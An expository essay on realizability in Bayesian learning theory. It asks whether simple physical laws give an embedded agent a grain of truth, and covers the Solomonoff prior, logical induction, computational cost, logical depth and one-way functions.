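# Whether simple physical laws make an embedded agent's world realizable

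## What it means for an agent's world to be realizable

Realizability is an assumption in the mathematical theory of learning. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule starts with a set of candidate descriptions of its world and adjusts its confidence in each as it makes observations. Its world is realizable if one of the candidates is exactly right, and many proofs that such an agent learns well depend on this. An agent that is a physical part of its world is much smaller than that world, so it seems unable to hold an exact description of it. But if the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe fit into a short computer program, that program is a complete description small enough for the agent to store. This raises the question of why the agent could not simply include the program among its candidates.

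### Ninety-nine hypotheses about a coin

A hypothesis is a complete rule for assigning probabilities to an agent's next observation, given all the earlier ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" interchangeably. For an agent watching repeated coin flips, "heads with probability 65% on every flip" is a hypothesis, but "heads somewhere between 50% and 75% of the time" is only a partial one, because it gives no definite probability for the next flip.

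Suppose the agent considers 99 hypotheses, one for each bias from 1% to 99%, and starts by giving each a probability of 1/99. These starting probabilities are its prior. The 99 hypotheses are its hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which it gives some probability before it learns anything. After each flip, the agent multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If 65 of the first 100 flips come up heads, the 65% hypothesis will have about 97 times the weight of the 50% hypothesis.

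If the coin lands heads 65% of the time, with each flip independent of the others, then a hypothesis in the class describes this world exactly, so the world is realizable. Equivalently, the prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it assigns the true hypothesis a non-zero probability. That probability is 1/99 here, but one part in 10^90 would also satisfy the definition.

Now suppose that a hidden mechanism makes the coin alternate strictly between heads and tails. None of the 99 hypotheses describes that, so the agent has a misspecified prior, one that gives the true world probability zero. More data cannot fix this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weights, and a weight of zero stays zero. In Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a hypothesis with prior probability zero counts as "refuted from the beginning". The agent's estimate of the chance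 of heads drifts towards 50% and stays there, even though each flip is predictable from the one before.

### What the assumption buys

The classic guarantee for the realizable case is the merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let P be the true probability distribution over everything the agent will ever observe, and let Q be the agent's distribution, the weighted average of its hypotheses. Suppose Q gives probability zero only to events that also have probability zero under P. Then, with P-probability one, the agent's forecasts converge to the true ones as observations accumulate. A grain of truth is enough to meet the condition. If the true hypothesis has weight 1/99, for example, Q gives every event at least 1/99 of its true probability, so every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q.

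The proof divides the probability that P assigned to the observations so far by the probability that Q assigned to them. In the coin example this ratio can never exceed 99, and ratios of this kind settle to a limit in the long run. If the agent's predictions kept differing from the true probabilities, new observations would keep changing the ratio, so once it has settled the two must very nearly agree.

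"Agree" has a demanding sense here. Under the theorem, the largest gap in probability over all events definable on the infinite future, including those about long-run frequencies, shrinks to zero. A simulation in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an openly published economics lecture, shows that forecasts of the next observation can converge much sooner. Two agents watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, one initially expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, but their largest disagreement about the whole future is still 0.23.

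The two agents in that simulation spread their priors smoothly over all biases between 0 and 1, as textbooks usually do, so any single bias has probability zero. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins therefore does not apply to a coin with one fixed bias, and as QuantEcon points out, the forecasts converge for a different reason. The list of 99 biases above avoids this problem, because every hypothesis on a countable list can be given positive probability. Computer programs also form a countable list, so the same is true of them.

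The theorem guarantees only that the agent's forecasts converge, so the agent may remain forever undecided between two hypotheses that agree about everything it will in fact observe. If the agent also acts, this convergence is guaranteed only along the path it actually follows. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that such an agent may keep false beliefs about what would have happened under another policy. For example, an agent that always flips the left-hand of two coins may learn that coin's bias perfectly and remain wrong about the other's. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the forecasts take to become good.

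A condition slightly weaker than realizability gives the same result, since the Blackwell-Dubins condition on zero-probability events does not strictly require a grain of truth. A much weaker condition would not be enough. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a converse in 1994, restated by Leike, that under a mild side condition, an agent whose forecasts merge with the truth in the strong sense must have met the Blackwell-Dubins condition from the start.

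### The Solomonoff prior and its loss bound

To have a grain of truth in as many worlds as possible, an agent needs a very large hypothesis class. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964 that has room for every computable law. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it a program written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The probability of hitting on a particular program of length ℓ is 2^−ℓ. The Solomonoff prior gives a string of observations x the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with x:

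M(x) = sum of 2^−(length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Short programs dominate the sum, so M gives simpler explanations more weight. The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. M is also, in effect, a weighted average over hypotheses, where a hypothesis of description length K has a weight of roughly 2^−K. A program's weight does not depend on how long it takes to run.

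A complete physics that took 300 bits to write down would start with a probability of only about 2^−300, or 5 × 10^−91. How much this lowers the agent's score depends on the scoring rule, which is usually log loss. Under log loss, a forecaster who gave probability q to what then happened loses log 1/q, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. Forecasting a fair coin at 50% loses one bit per flip, and a confident correct forecast loses almost nothing. Because the probabilities of successive observations multiply, their losses add, and the total loss on a sequence x is the log of one over the probability the forecaster gave the whole sequence.

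The bound then takes two lines. Write w(h) for the prior weight of a hypothesis h, and h(x) for the probability that h gives to x. M is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(h) · h(x), so

M(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x), and therefore

log 1/M(x) ≤ log 1/h(x) + log 1/w(h).

The agent's total loss exceeds that of h by at most log 1/w(h). For a weight of 2^−300, the excess is at most 300 bits, the loss from predicting 300 fair coin flips, no matter how many observations the agent makes. If the 300-bit law is true and deterministic, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* also bounds the agent's errors directly. The error at each step is one minus the probability the agent gave to what actually happened next, and these errors sum to less than 208 over the whole future.

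The number 300 is the length of a program, which depends on the programming language and hence on the choice of universal computer. For any two universal computers, description lengths differ by at most a constant, but Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff induction* that the choice of computer can make the difference for a particular string arbitrarily large. So "physics is simple" always means simple in some reasonable language.

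The derivation does not assume that h is true. Sterkenburg states the bound for every hypothesis in the class and every finite sequence of observations, whatever produced them. The bound therefore holds for the alternating coin, even though the agent predicts it no better than chance. After 1,000 flips, the agent with 99 biases has lost between 1,000 and 1,007 bits, which is within log 99, or 6.6 bits, of the loss of its best hypothesis, "50% every time". The hypothesis "they alternate", which the agent does not have, would have lost nothing.

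The bound ensures that the agent predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis. If the world is realizable, the truth is among those hypotheses, and the agent's forecasts are nearly right, because no forecaster can expect a lower log loss than the truth. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, apply this to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which uses the Solomonoff prior to choose its actions. AIXI can forecast about as well as any computable forecaster without assuming that the world is computable, but the known theorems that it also acts well do assume realizability. A misspecified prior can also cause other problems, such as wrong estimates of hidden causes, even when the loss stays bounded.

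### Length, running cost and search cost

The 300 bits measure a loss in forecasting accuracy. They don't include the computation the agent needs to make the forecasts, which can be large even when the law is simple. The length of a law, the computation needed to run it, and the computation needed to find it among its rivals are three separate quantities.

A short program can require an enormous amount of computation. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation fits on a page or two, but no computer that anyone could build would finish its first move. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the links between learning and data compression, concludes that for this reason the classical notion of description length is not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning. The alignment theorist Vanessa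 Kosoy's objection to the appeal to simple physics rests on the amount of computation required.

One could try to build running time into the prior, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does by dividing each program's weight by the number of steps it takes to produce the data. But the penalty in bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A program that needs 2^60 steps loses a further 60 bits of weight, while an agent that wants its forecasts still has to carry out all 2^60 steps, about a billion billion.

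Finding the law is a separate obstacle, and it can be infeasible even when the law is short and quick to run. For example, a pseudorandom function is a rule with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can compute the function quickly, but its outputs look like noise to any efficient observer without the key. Suppose a world's observations come from such a rule with a 300-bit key, so that the law is quick to run and little longer than the key. The Solomonoff mixture would lose a few hundred bits and then predict almost perfectly. If the usual conjectures of cryptography hold, an agent with a realistic computing budget will keep losing about one bit per binary observation, because it has no workable way to find the key, and trying every key would take up to 2^300 attempts.

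Even deciding whether a short and fast program for some data exists is a hard problem. Goldberg and colleagues describe a standard version, which is to decide whether any program within a given length limit and time limit produces a given string. A learner needs more than a yes-or-no answer, since it has to find the program, or at least something that forecasts as well.

The Solomonoff mixture avoids both drawbacks only because it cannot be run. It sums over all programs, including those that never finish, and no algorithm can compute the resulting forecasts. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no cleverer design can get around this. For any forecaster that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the forecaster on the bits so far and adding whichever bit it considered no more likely than the other. The forecaster then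 loses at least one bit at every step. Yet the program that generates the sequence is the forecaster's code with a few lines added, and it takes hardly more computation than the forecaster does. Every agent that can run therefore has some computable world missing from its hypothesis class, and that world can be about as short to describe as the agent.

### An agent inside its world

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about and acts in, as every person and every computer is. Demski and Garrabrant contrast it with agents like AIXI, which are larger than their environments and only exchange signals with them. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it seems to have no room for even one hypothesis that describes the world in every detail. Such a hypothesis would also have to describe the agent, including the hypothesis itself, and *Embedded World-Models*, an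 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that an agent "can't fit inside its own head".

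## The case that simple laws are enough

The case for realizability starts from the fact that a program can be much smaller than its output. Running a program for the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe would produce everything that ever happens, including the agent, but the agent only has to store the program. A program of 500 bits takes up 63 bytes, about as much as one line of plain text.

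With the Solomonoff prior, the agent would have a grain of truth. By the loss bound, not knowing the laws from the start would add at most 500 bits to its loss over its whole future, far less than the data in one second of ordinary video.

This case does not require proof that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. In an abstract reproduced in *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction*, Tom Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's method cannot justify Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and that the method's real assumption is "effectiveness", or computability. A defender of realizability can accept this. The case requires the true laws to be computable, and their simplicity matters because it keeps the loss small.

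### Tegmark's argument

In *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1996) argued that the universe as a whole has a description length close to zero, however complicated its contents look. He compared it to the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. A picture of the set seems to contain a vast amount of information, but a very short program can draw it. For each point c, the program starts from z = 0, repeatedly replaces z with z² + c, and checks whether z grows without limit.

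Tegmark assumes that the universe shortly after the Big Bang had a simple, highly symmetric wavefunction, the mathematical object that represents a quantum state. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out a perfectly even spread of matter, so this wavefunction combined many slightly different arrangements. Gravity then amplified the tiny differences into large ones. If the wavefunction always follows the Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum states change over time, it now combines an enormous number of visibly different worlds, including one in which the Earth formed a metre further north.

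Each observer sees only one of these worlds, or branches. Describing that branch alone would take an enormous number of bits, while describing all the branches together takes only the initial wavefunction and the equation. Similarly, a short program can list every 1,000-digit number, but most of those numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits.

The time needed to run the program plays no part in the argument, and Tegmark calls it "irrelevant".

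The simple initial state is an assumption. Tegmark doesn't think it "particularly outrageous" to suppose that the universe began in something like the vacuum state of a theory that physicists have yet to find. *Anthropic Selection for a Low-Entropy Past* (2024) argues for a weaker claim, that the number of bits needed to describe the initial state does not grow with the size of the universe. If the initial state were chosen at random from all the possibilities, any computer able to model the universe's entropy would have to be larger than the universe. The argument does not establish how many bits are needed, and that number depends on the choice of encoding.

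Tegmark also assumes that the wavefunction never collapses. In some versions of quantum mechanics, a measurement makes it jump at random to a single outcome. Tegmark concedes that the argument would fail if this happened, because each measurement of a particle's spin would add one bit to the description of the universe. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, lists other, speculative physics that would undermine it, such as Stephen Hawking's idea that evaporating black holes destroy information, or experiments in which separate branches influence each other. Ćirković also objects that only the information within a branch is physically relevant, since all of an observer's data come from that branch. This matters for the agent too, because it cannot work out from the laws alone which branch, or which place within a branch, its observations come from.

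### Laws that include chance

Realizability does not depend on Tegmark's view of quantum mechanics. A hypothesis only has to give the right probabilities, so it can be exactly true of a random process without predicting the outcomes. The Solomonoff prior includes such hypotheses because a program can keep reading random bits while it runs and use them to simulate chance events.

Suppose that an agent measures the spins of a million particles, each with a 50% chance of "up", and that the true laws take 500 bits to write down. A forecaster who knew the laws would lose one bit per measurement, or a million bits. The agent would lose at most 1,000,500 bits. If the wavefunction really collapses, the laws stay the same length even though a record of everything that has happened gets longer with every measurement.

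A defender can treat the initial state in the same way. As Tegmark explains, cosmologists usually model the early variations in the density of matter as random, and a single mathematical function often describes all their statistics. A hypothesis could give the probabilities of the possible initial states instead of specifying one. If the initial state was a random draw from that distribution, the hypothesis would be exactly right.

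### Attempts to count the bits

The figure of 500 bits comes from *Complexity and Intelligence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky put the description length of the whole universe, with all its quantum branches, at "500 bits, or whatever the size of the true laws of physics". The wording shows that the number is a placeholder, and Yudkowsky gave no calculation. When a reader later asked where it came from, one commenter said it was a guess and not meant to be accurate. Another suggested that it came from string theory, which by some estimates allows about 2^500 possible universes, so picking one out takes 500 bits. A third pointed out that a program would also have to contain string theory itself.

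In the early 1990s, the physicists Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh counted the bits needed to specify the constants of the Standard Model in *Seeking inspiration from the Standard Model in order to go beyond it*. The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. For a constant with measured value k and uncertainty Δk, they counted log₂(k/Δk) bits, so a constant known to one part in a thousand contributes about ten. They added a few bits for constants of surprising size, such as quark masses far smaller than theory would suggest. The total for all the constants was 143 to 155 bits.

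They also counted the bits in the theory's structure by asking how many alternatives of equal or lower complexity physicists could have found instead. For example, three dimensions of space and one of time is one of nine such possibilities, or about three bits. The structure came to 115 bits, which they reduced to 21 by explaining most of the particles' properties with a few general principles. Gravity added about ten. They estimated that the Standard Model contains roughly 200 bits of unexplained information.

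A program for physics would have to be longer than this, because Nielsen and colleagues left out the principles of quantum mechanics and quantum field theory, which they expected would take "a huge amount of information" to explain from scratch. Their total also depends on how precisely physicists have measured the constants, so it rises as measurements improve. If no program can generate all the digits of some constant, then no program states the laws exactly, and the world is not realizable for an agent with the Solomonoff prior.

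Computer code gives a rough idea of how much longer the program might be. One commenter had simulated the strong nuclear force in a few hundred lines and expected the rest of the Standard Model to add only a few more. Another put this at a few dozen kilobits. A third started from general-purpose equation solvers of about a megabyte, or 8 million bits. All these programs compute approximations, and none includes a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists do not yet have.

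The evidence for the figure of 500 is very weak, but the argument for realizability would work almost as well with a number thousands of times larger. A program of 8 million bits would still fit easily on a phone, and the loss from not knowing it at the start would equal the loss from predicting 8 million coin flips, spread over the agent's whole future.

### Knowing the laws without their consequences

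Demski and Garrabrant accept much of this, though they doubt that standard Bayesian theory can describe embedded agents. In *Embedded World-Models*, they grant that an agent smaller than its world might still contain the right model of it, because the agent "might know the true physics and initial conditions" but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. They add that whether this is possible depends on how the terms are defined, and they find the scenario realistic, since people get by with approximations all the time.

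They answer that this agent does not know the physics in the sense Bayesian theory requires, because "a Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs." Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* defines it as giving probability 1 to every logical consequence of what one is certain of.

The requirement follows from the ordinary rules of probability. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as that 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, if a deterministic program for physics implies that a detector will click at noon tomorrow, an agent that is certain of the program must be certain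 of the click. If the agent gives the click a probability of 50% because it has not had time to run the program, it violates the rules of probability.

The agent's doubt about the click is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things it already knows. The agent can reduce this doubt by thinking more, without any new observation, but it can't learn how a coin landed in another room just by thinking.

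The case for realizability relies on theorems about the probabilities that the agent's forecasts actually contain. An agent that cannot compute those probabilities gets no guarantee from the theorems, even if it has the right program in memory. One could reply that no real reasoner is logically omniscient and that Bayesian theory describes an ideal to approach, but the agent would still lack the guarantee. Lopez-Wild describes a recent exchange about the value of such ideals, in which Jennifer Carr defends studying perfectly rational, computationally unlimited believers, while David Thorstad argues for standards that real agents can meet.

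### No credit for undeclared predictions

The problem also affects learning, because Bayes' rule uses the probability each hypothesis gave to what the agent then saw. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that hasn't worked out what a hypothesis predicts doesn't know how much credit to give it.

Suppose an agent observes a stream of bits and considers two hypotheses. One is that the bits are fair coin flips, with a weight of about 1/2. The other is a physics program with a weight of 2^−500 that would predict every bit correctly if the agent could run it. Each correct prediction would double the program's weight relative to the coin hypothesis. The two would have equal weight after 499 bits, and after 520 the program would be about two million times as likely.

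If the agent cannot run the program, it has to substitute something for the missing predictions. If it uses 50% each time, the program does exactly as well as the coin hypothesis, so its relative weight never changes. The agent will lose one bit per observation indefinitely, far exceeding the 500 bits that were supposed to be the most it could lose by not knowing the true hypothesis. The true hypothesis has a non-zero prior, so the agent has its grain of truth but gets no benefit from it.

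The agent could credit a program for old observations once it has worked out that the program implies them, as scientists do with theories. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of general relativity, which gained strong support by explaining an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had long known about. This helps wherever the consequences are easy enough to work out, but it is harder to turn into a general rule. An obvious attempt is to give probabilities to mathematical statements as well, and to update by Bayes' rule on each new theorem the agent proves.

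According to Demski and Garrabrant, this fails because realizability is also a problem for the agent's beliefs about mathematics. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no probability distribution a computer can calculate is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. The agent's prior over mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis. As the agent updates on more true theorems, its beliefs can swing back and forth instead of settling on reasonable estimates.

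### What logical induction offers

Garrabrant and colleagues found a different way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. They treat each statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow process of deduction keeps proving theorems, while traders try to profit from prices that look wrong. Each trader must use a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss.

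The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this standard. For any one trader, one can find prices at which that trader would not trade. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders to a single combined trader and sets prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

Prices set in this way have many of the properties that a defender of realizability would want. If nobody can find a quick way to predict the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. If a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the inductor learns this, often long before it could run the program on those cases. In the limit, its forecasts of sequences are at least as good as those of the Solomonoff prior, up to a constant loss.

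Applied to physics, this gives a precise meaning to inferring the consequences "very approximately". An agent could be certain of the program for its world, assign sensible probabilities to the program's output, and improve those probabilities by thinking. No efficient trader could exploit the agent without limit, even though it would not be logically omniscient.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are weak in practice. Most describe what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how long it takes, so an agent can't use them to decide whether to trust its forecast for noon tomorrow. The algorithm also uses computing resources inefficiently, and they call it "ultimately impractical". Logical induction does not restore realizability either. Its guarantees come from the absence of profitable trades, and they hold whether or not any hypothesis in the agent's class is exactly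 true.

A further objection concerns agents that act, since few guarantees exist for them when their world is outside their hypothesis class. Partly for this reason, Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose hypotheses may describe only part of their world. In a discussion of that work, a commenter objected that logical induction has no "interesting guarantees in reinforcement learning", the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. The usual guarantee in that field is a limit on regret, which is how much worse the agent does than the best policy for its world.

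Good prices don't provide such a limit. A trader can profit from a wrong price only if something eventually settles the question, and the agent's own choices affect which questions get settled. If the agent never tries an action, it may never learn what would have happened, and its estimate can stay wrong without any trader profiting. The agent also has to decide which calculations are worth making before it acts, and Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm does not address this.

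## The case that the world is simple but too costly to compute

Kosoy and other defenders of infra-Bayesianism take the objection further, arguing that simple physical laws don't help a bounded agent unless running them also takes little compute, and that running the laws of our universe takes a lot.

### From "simple" to "simple and cheap"

A commenter in a discussion of Kosoy and Appel's theory argued that a common justification for Solomonoff induction, which is forecasting with the Solomonoff prior, implies that nobody can do it. The justification is that we live in a simple universe, which a program could generate. Such a universe can't contain a machine that produces Solomonoff's forecasts. If it did, an algorithm could compute the forecasts by running the universe's program and reading the machine's output, but no algorithm can carry out Solomonoff induction.

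A simple universe could still contain a bounded Solomonoff inductor, an agent that considers only the programs it can run with the time and memory it has. But simplicity is no longer enough to justify the agent's prior. An unbounded inductor has a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives the true hypothesis nonzero probability, if a short program generates the universe. A bounded inductor must also be able to run that program within its limits. The commenter assumes that our universe does not meet this second condition. If so, a Bayesian who relies on bounded Solomonoff induction is assuming something false.

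Kosoy made a similar point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A Bayesian agent can only work with probability distributions that it can compute. Being unsure which of them is right doesn't remove this limit, because a weighted average of distributions is itself a distribution that the agent must be able to compute. All its hypotheses therefore take little computation, and the agent is certain that the world does too. No observation can change this certainty, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief" and considers wrong.

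If the true hypothesis does take more computation than the agent has, the agent's prior is misspecified, but its forecasts may still be accurate. Suppose the coin in the earlier example has a true bias of 64.5%. The agent with 99 hypotheses is then also wrongly certain that one of them is true, yet its forecasts will end up within about half a percentage point of the truth. Misspecification does serious harm only when every hypothesis the agent can compute predicts its observations poorly.

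The argument also applies when the agent is not part of its world. A commenter noted that an environment entirely outside the agent could still be too complex for the agent to model precisely, for instance because it contains other agents that are as complex as the agent itself.

### A known law that takes too long to run

Suppose an agent observes its world one bit at a time. The world's law takes a short string of bits, the seed, and scrambles it with a fixed rule 2^80 times, each time applying the rule to the previous result. The agent then sees the first bit of the resulting string. Another 2^80 rounds produce the next bit. The agent knows both the rule and the seed, so it has nothing left to learn about the law.

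At 10^9 rounds a second, the agent would need about 38 million years to compute a single bit. More computers would not help, because each round needs the result of the one before. If the rule scrambles well and has no shortcut, the agent can do no better than to treat the bits as coin flips, and it incurs a loss of one bit per observation for as long as it exists. All of its uncertainty is logical. A law a thousand times longer but quick to compute would be far more useful to this agent.

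Whether this world is realizable depends on what counts as having a hypothesis. If storing a program is enough, the agent has the true hypothesis and gives it probability one. If the agent must also be able to compute the probabilities that the program implies, the true hypothesis is missing from its class. The agent's forecasts are equally bad on either reading. The defender of realizability relies on the first reading and Kosoy on the second. As noted earlier, the theorems about learning favour the second.

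### What it would cost to run the universe

The commenter who said that our universe takes a lot of computation to run gave no evidence for it. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* provides some, by estimating how much computing the universe could have done since the Big Bang. The Margolus–Levitin theorem in quantum mechanics limits the number of elementary operations a system can perform per second to 2E/πħ, where E is its energy above the lowest possible level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter close enough for its light to have reached us, multiplied by the age of the universe, and got about 10^120 operations. A similar calculation from entropy gave about 10^90 bits of memory, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too.

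Lloyd also treats these figures as the minimum that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. An agent inside the universe has only a tiny share of those resources. By the same formula, a one-kilogram computer that used all its mass as energy could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. After ten billion years it would have completed about one part in 10^52 of the simulation. For comparison, Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, that all the world's computers had performed 10^31 operations in the two years up to about 2001.

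The minimum is based on the assumption that a simulation must take as many operations as the universe performs, but some systems can be simulated in fewer operations than they perform. An astronomer can calculate where a lone planet will be after a million orbits without tracing each one. Physicists call this fast-forwarding. *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (2023) lists several kinds of quantum system that allow it, including those whose local interactions have the same effect in any order. If the universe as a whole allowed it, Lloyd's figure would be a poor guide to how much computation is needed to predict it.

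There is strong evidence that no shortcut works for all systems. A theorem in *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements* (2016) rests on a puzzle about a path through as many as 2^n points. A solver gets one end of the path and a quick rule for finding each point's neighbours, and must find the other end. Following the path point by point can take about 2^n steps. But one can describe a quantum system that, roughly speaking, moves along the path by itself, so a general method of fast-forwarding would find the other end quickly. This puzzle is as hard as any problem that an ordinary computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, and few researchers expect quantum computers to solve all of those quickly. As its title indicates, *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* extends the negative result to many processors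 working in parallel. This matches the assumption in the toy world that extra computers don't help.

Lee, Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi (2026), in *Sustained growth of quantum circuit complexity in many-body Hamiltonian dynamics*, prove that almost all systems in a large family have no shortcut. This is stronger than showing that no single method works for every system. The systems consist of n quantum bits on a grid that interact only over short distances, under laws that do not change with time. For almost every choice of interaction strengths, the number of operations needed grows faster than any power of n, even if someone has unlimited time to design a separate method for each starting state and each later moment. The exceptions have measure zero, so a random choice of strengths has zero probability of being one.

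The proof is a counting argument. Every state that can be prepared with G operations lies close to one of roughly G^G reference states. Lee and colleagues show that almost every system in the family has energy levels with no exact coincidences. Such a system moves through such a wide range of states that it spends only a tiny fraction of its time near any one of them. Unless G is exponentially large, even its total time near all the reference states is negligible.

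The theorem suggests that shortcuts are rare, but it does not show that our universe lacks them. The known laws are highly symmetric, and rotational symmetry alone gives some distinct states exactly the same energy, which the proof assumes does not happen. The actual laws could therefore be among the exceptions. The result also concerns times that are exponentially long in the size of the system. Our universe is far younger than that, and Lee and colleagues do not establish how fast the difficulty grows at earlier times.

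Another of their results supports the case for realizability. Once a system has reached thermal equilibrium, any small region of it stays comparatively simple, even as the state of the whole system becomes exponentially hard to prepare. An observer who can only measure small regions would never notice this difficulty. For example, an agent does not need to simulate a whole sealed jar of gas to forecast a thermometer reading.

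### Logical depth

Most systems an agent wants to predict are not in equilibrium, so their history matters. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, describes a measure of this history called logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits. Bennett interprets it as the amount of computing that plausibly went into making the string.

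Depth is separate from description length. A deep string has a short description that takes a long time to unpack. A long row of ones is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin flips has a high description length, but it is also shallow, because its shortest program is little more than a copy of the record. Bennett's example of depth is a row of cells that change colour according to a simple rule. If the row starts as a regular pattern with one small irregularity, it grows more intricate as the rule runs, and predicting a late stage from the start requires computing the stages in between.

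A more careful definition allows for programs that are nearly the shortest. A string has depth d at significance level s if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. Those extra bits count as ad hoc assumptions, such as part of the answer copied into the program, so any fast explanation of a deep string contains a good deal that is unexplained.

In the toy world with 2^80 rounds per bit, the record becomes deep once it is much longer than the law and the seed combined. The short explanation then takes too long for the agent to compute, and the explanations it can compute quickly are little better than lists of past observations. The dispute over realizability is about worlds like this, which have short laws and deep observations.

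A closed system's state usually becomes shallow again if the system runs for an immense time after reaching equilibrium. Describing such a state by its history requires giving the exact number of steps, which takes about as many bits as describing the state directly. The Earth, with its fossils and libraries, is far from that condition, which supports the commenter's premise for the parts of the world that an agent is likely to care about. However, depth measures how much computation it takes to reproduce a string exactly, and an agent may only need to forecast some features of it.

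### A cheap law with a hidden seed

The second toy world reverses the difficulty. The agent knows the law, which takes a fraction of a second to run, but not the 128-bit seed the world started from. The output is pseudorandom, as with the secret-key rule described earlier.

The agent gives each possible seed a prior probability of 2^−128. One of them is the true seed, so the hypothesis class contains an exact description of the world, which makes the world realizable. Each hypothesis also takes little compute to run. An agent that could apply Bayes' rule to all of them would have a total log loss of at most 128 bits, and after a few hundred observations it would almost certainly have identified the seed. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 seeds. At 10^18 tries a second, checking them all would take about 10^13 years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Until it finds the seed, the agent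 can predict each bit with no better than 50% accuracy, so it cannot learn this world in practice.

The example shows that, contrary to the "simple and cheap" argument, a universe being simple and easy to compute is not enough to justify bounded Solomonoff induction. The example's world meets both conditions, but the bounded agent still fails in it.

It doesn't support infra-Bayesianism, though, because pseudorandom bits look random to a bounded infra-Bayesian agent too, as a commenter in the same discussion acknowledged. No agent with realistic computing power can predict those bits, so theories of bounded agents can differ only in what they guarantee about everything else.

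### One-way functions

Worlds like this exist only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since recovering them from the product seems to be hard. Cryptographers generally assume that one-way functions exist. Proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

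Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin linked these functions to forecasting in 1990. According to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), they considered a task called universal extrapolation. A fast program that uses random bits prints a string, and the forecaster, given the beginning, has to sample a continuation with the right probabilities. They found that this task is infeasible exactly when one-way functions exist.

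One half of the equivalence uses a one-way function f and a program that picks x at random and prints f(x) followed by x. Anyone who could continue the string after f(x) would produce an input that gives f(x), and so would have reversed f. The other half treats a program as a function from its random bits to the beginning of its output. If no one-way functions exist, the forecaster can work backwards from that beginning to random bits that could have produced it, then run the program forwards to get a continuation.

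In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) trace how this became a result about Solomonoff induction. Impagliazzo and Levin only hinted at the connection, without proving it. Hirahara and Nanashima later proved that efficient universal induction is possible on average exactly when one-way functions do not exist. "On average" means that the algorithm handles most of the worlds that a short, fast program would pick at random, but is not guaranteed to handle all of them. Their paper *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* builds such learners for "Pessiland", a hypothetical situation in which many problems are hard on average but no one-way function exists.

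This average-case algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the computational depth of the world's program. Computational depth, which is related to Bennett's measure, is roughly the number of extra bits a description needs if it has to be quick to unpack. For the deepest programs, the algorithm is no better than trying every possibility.

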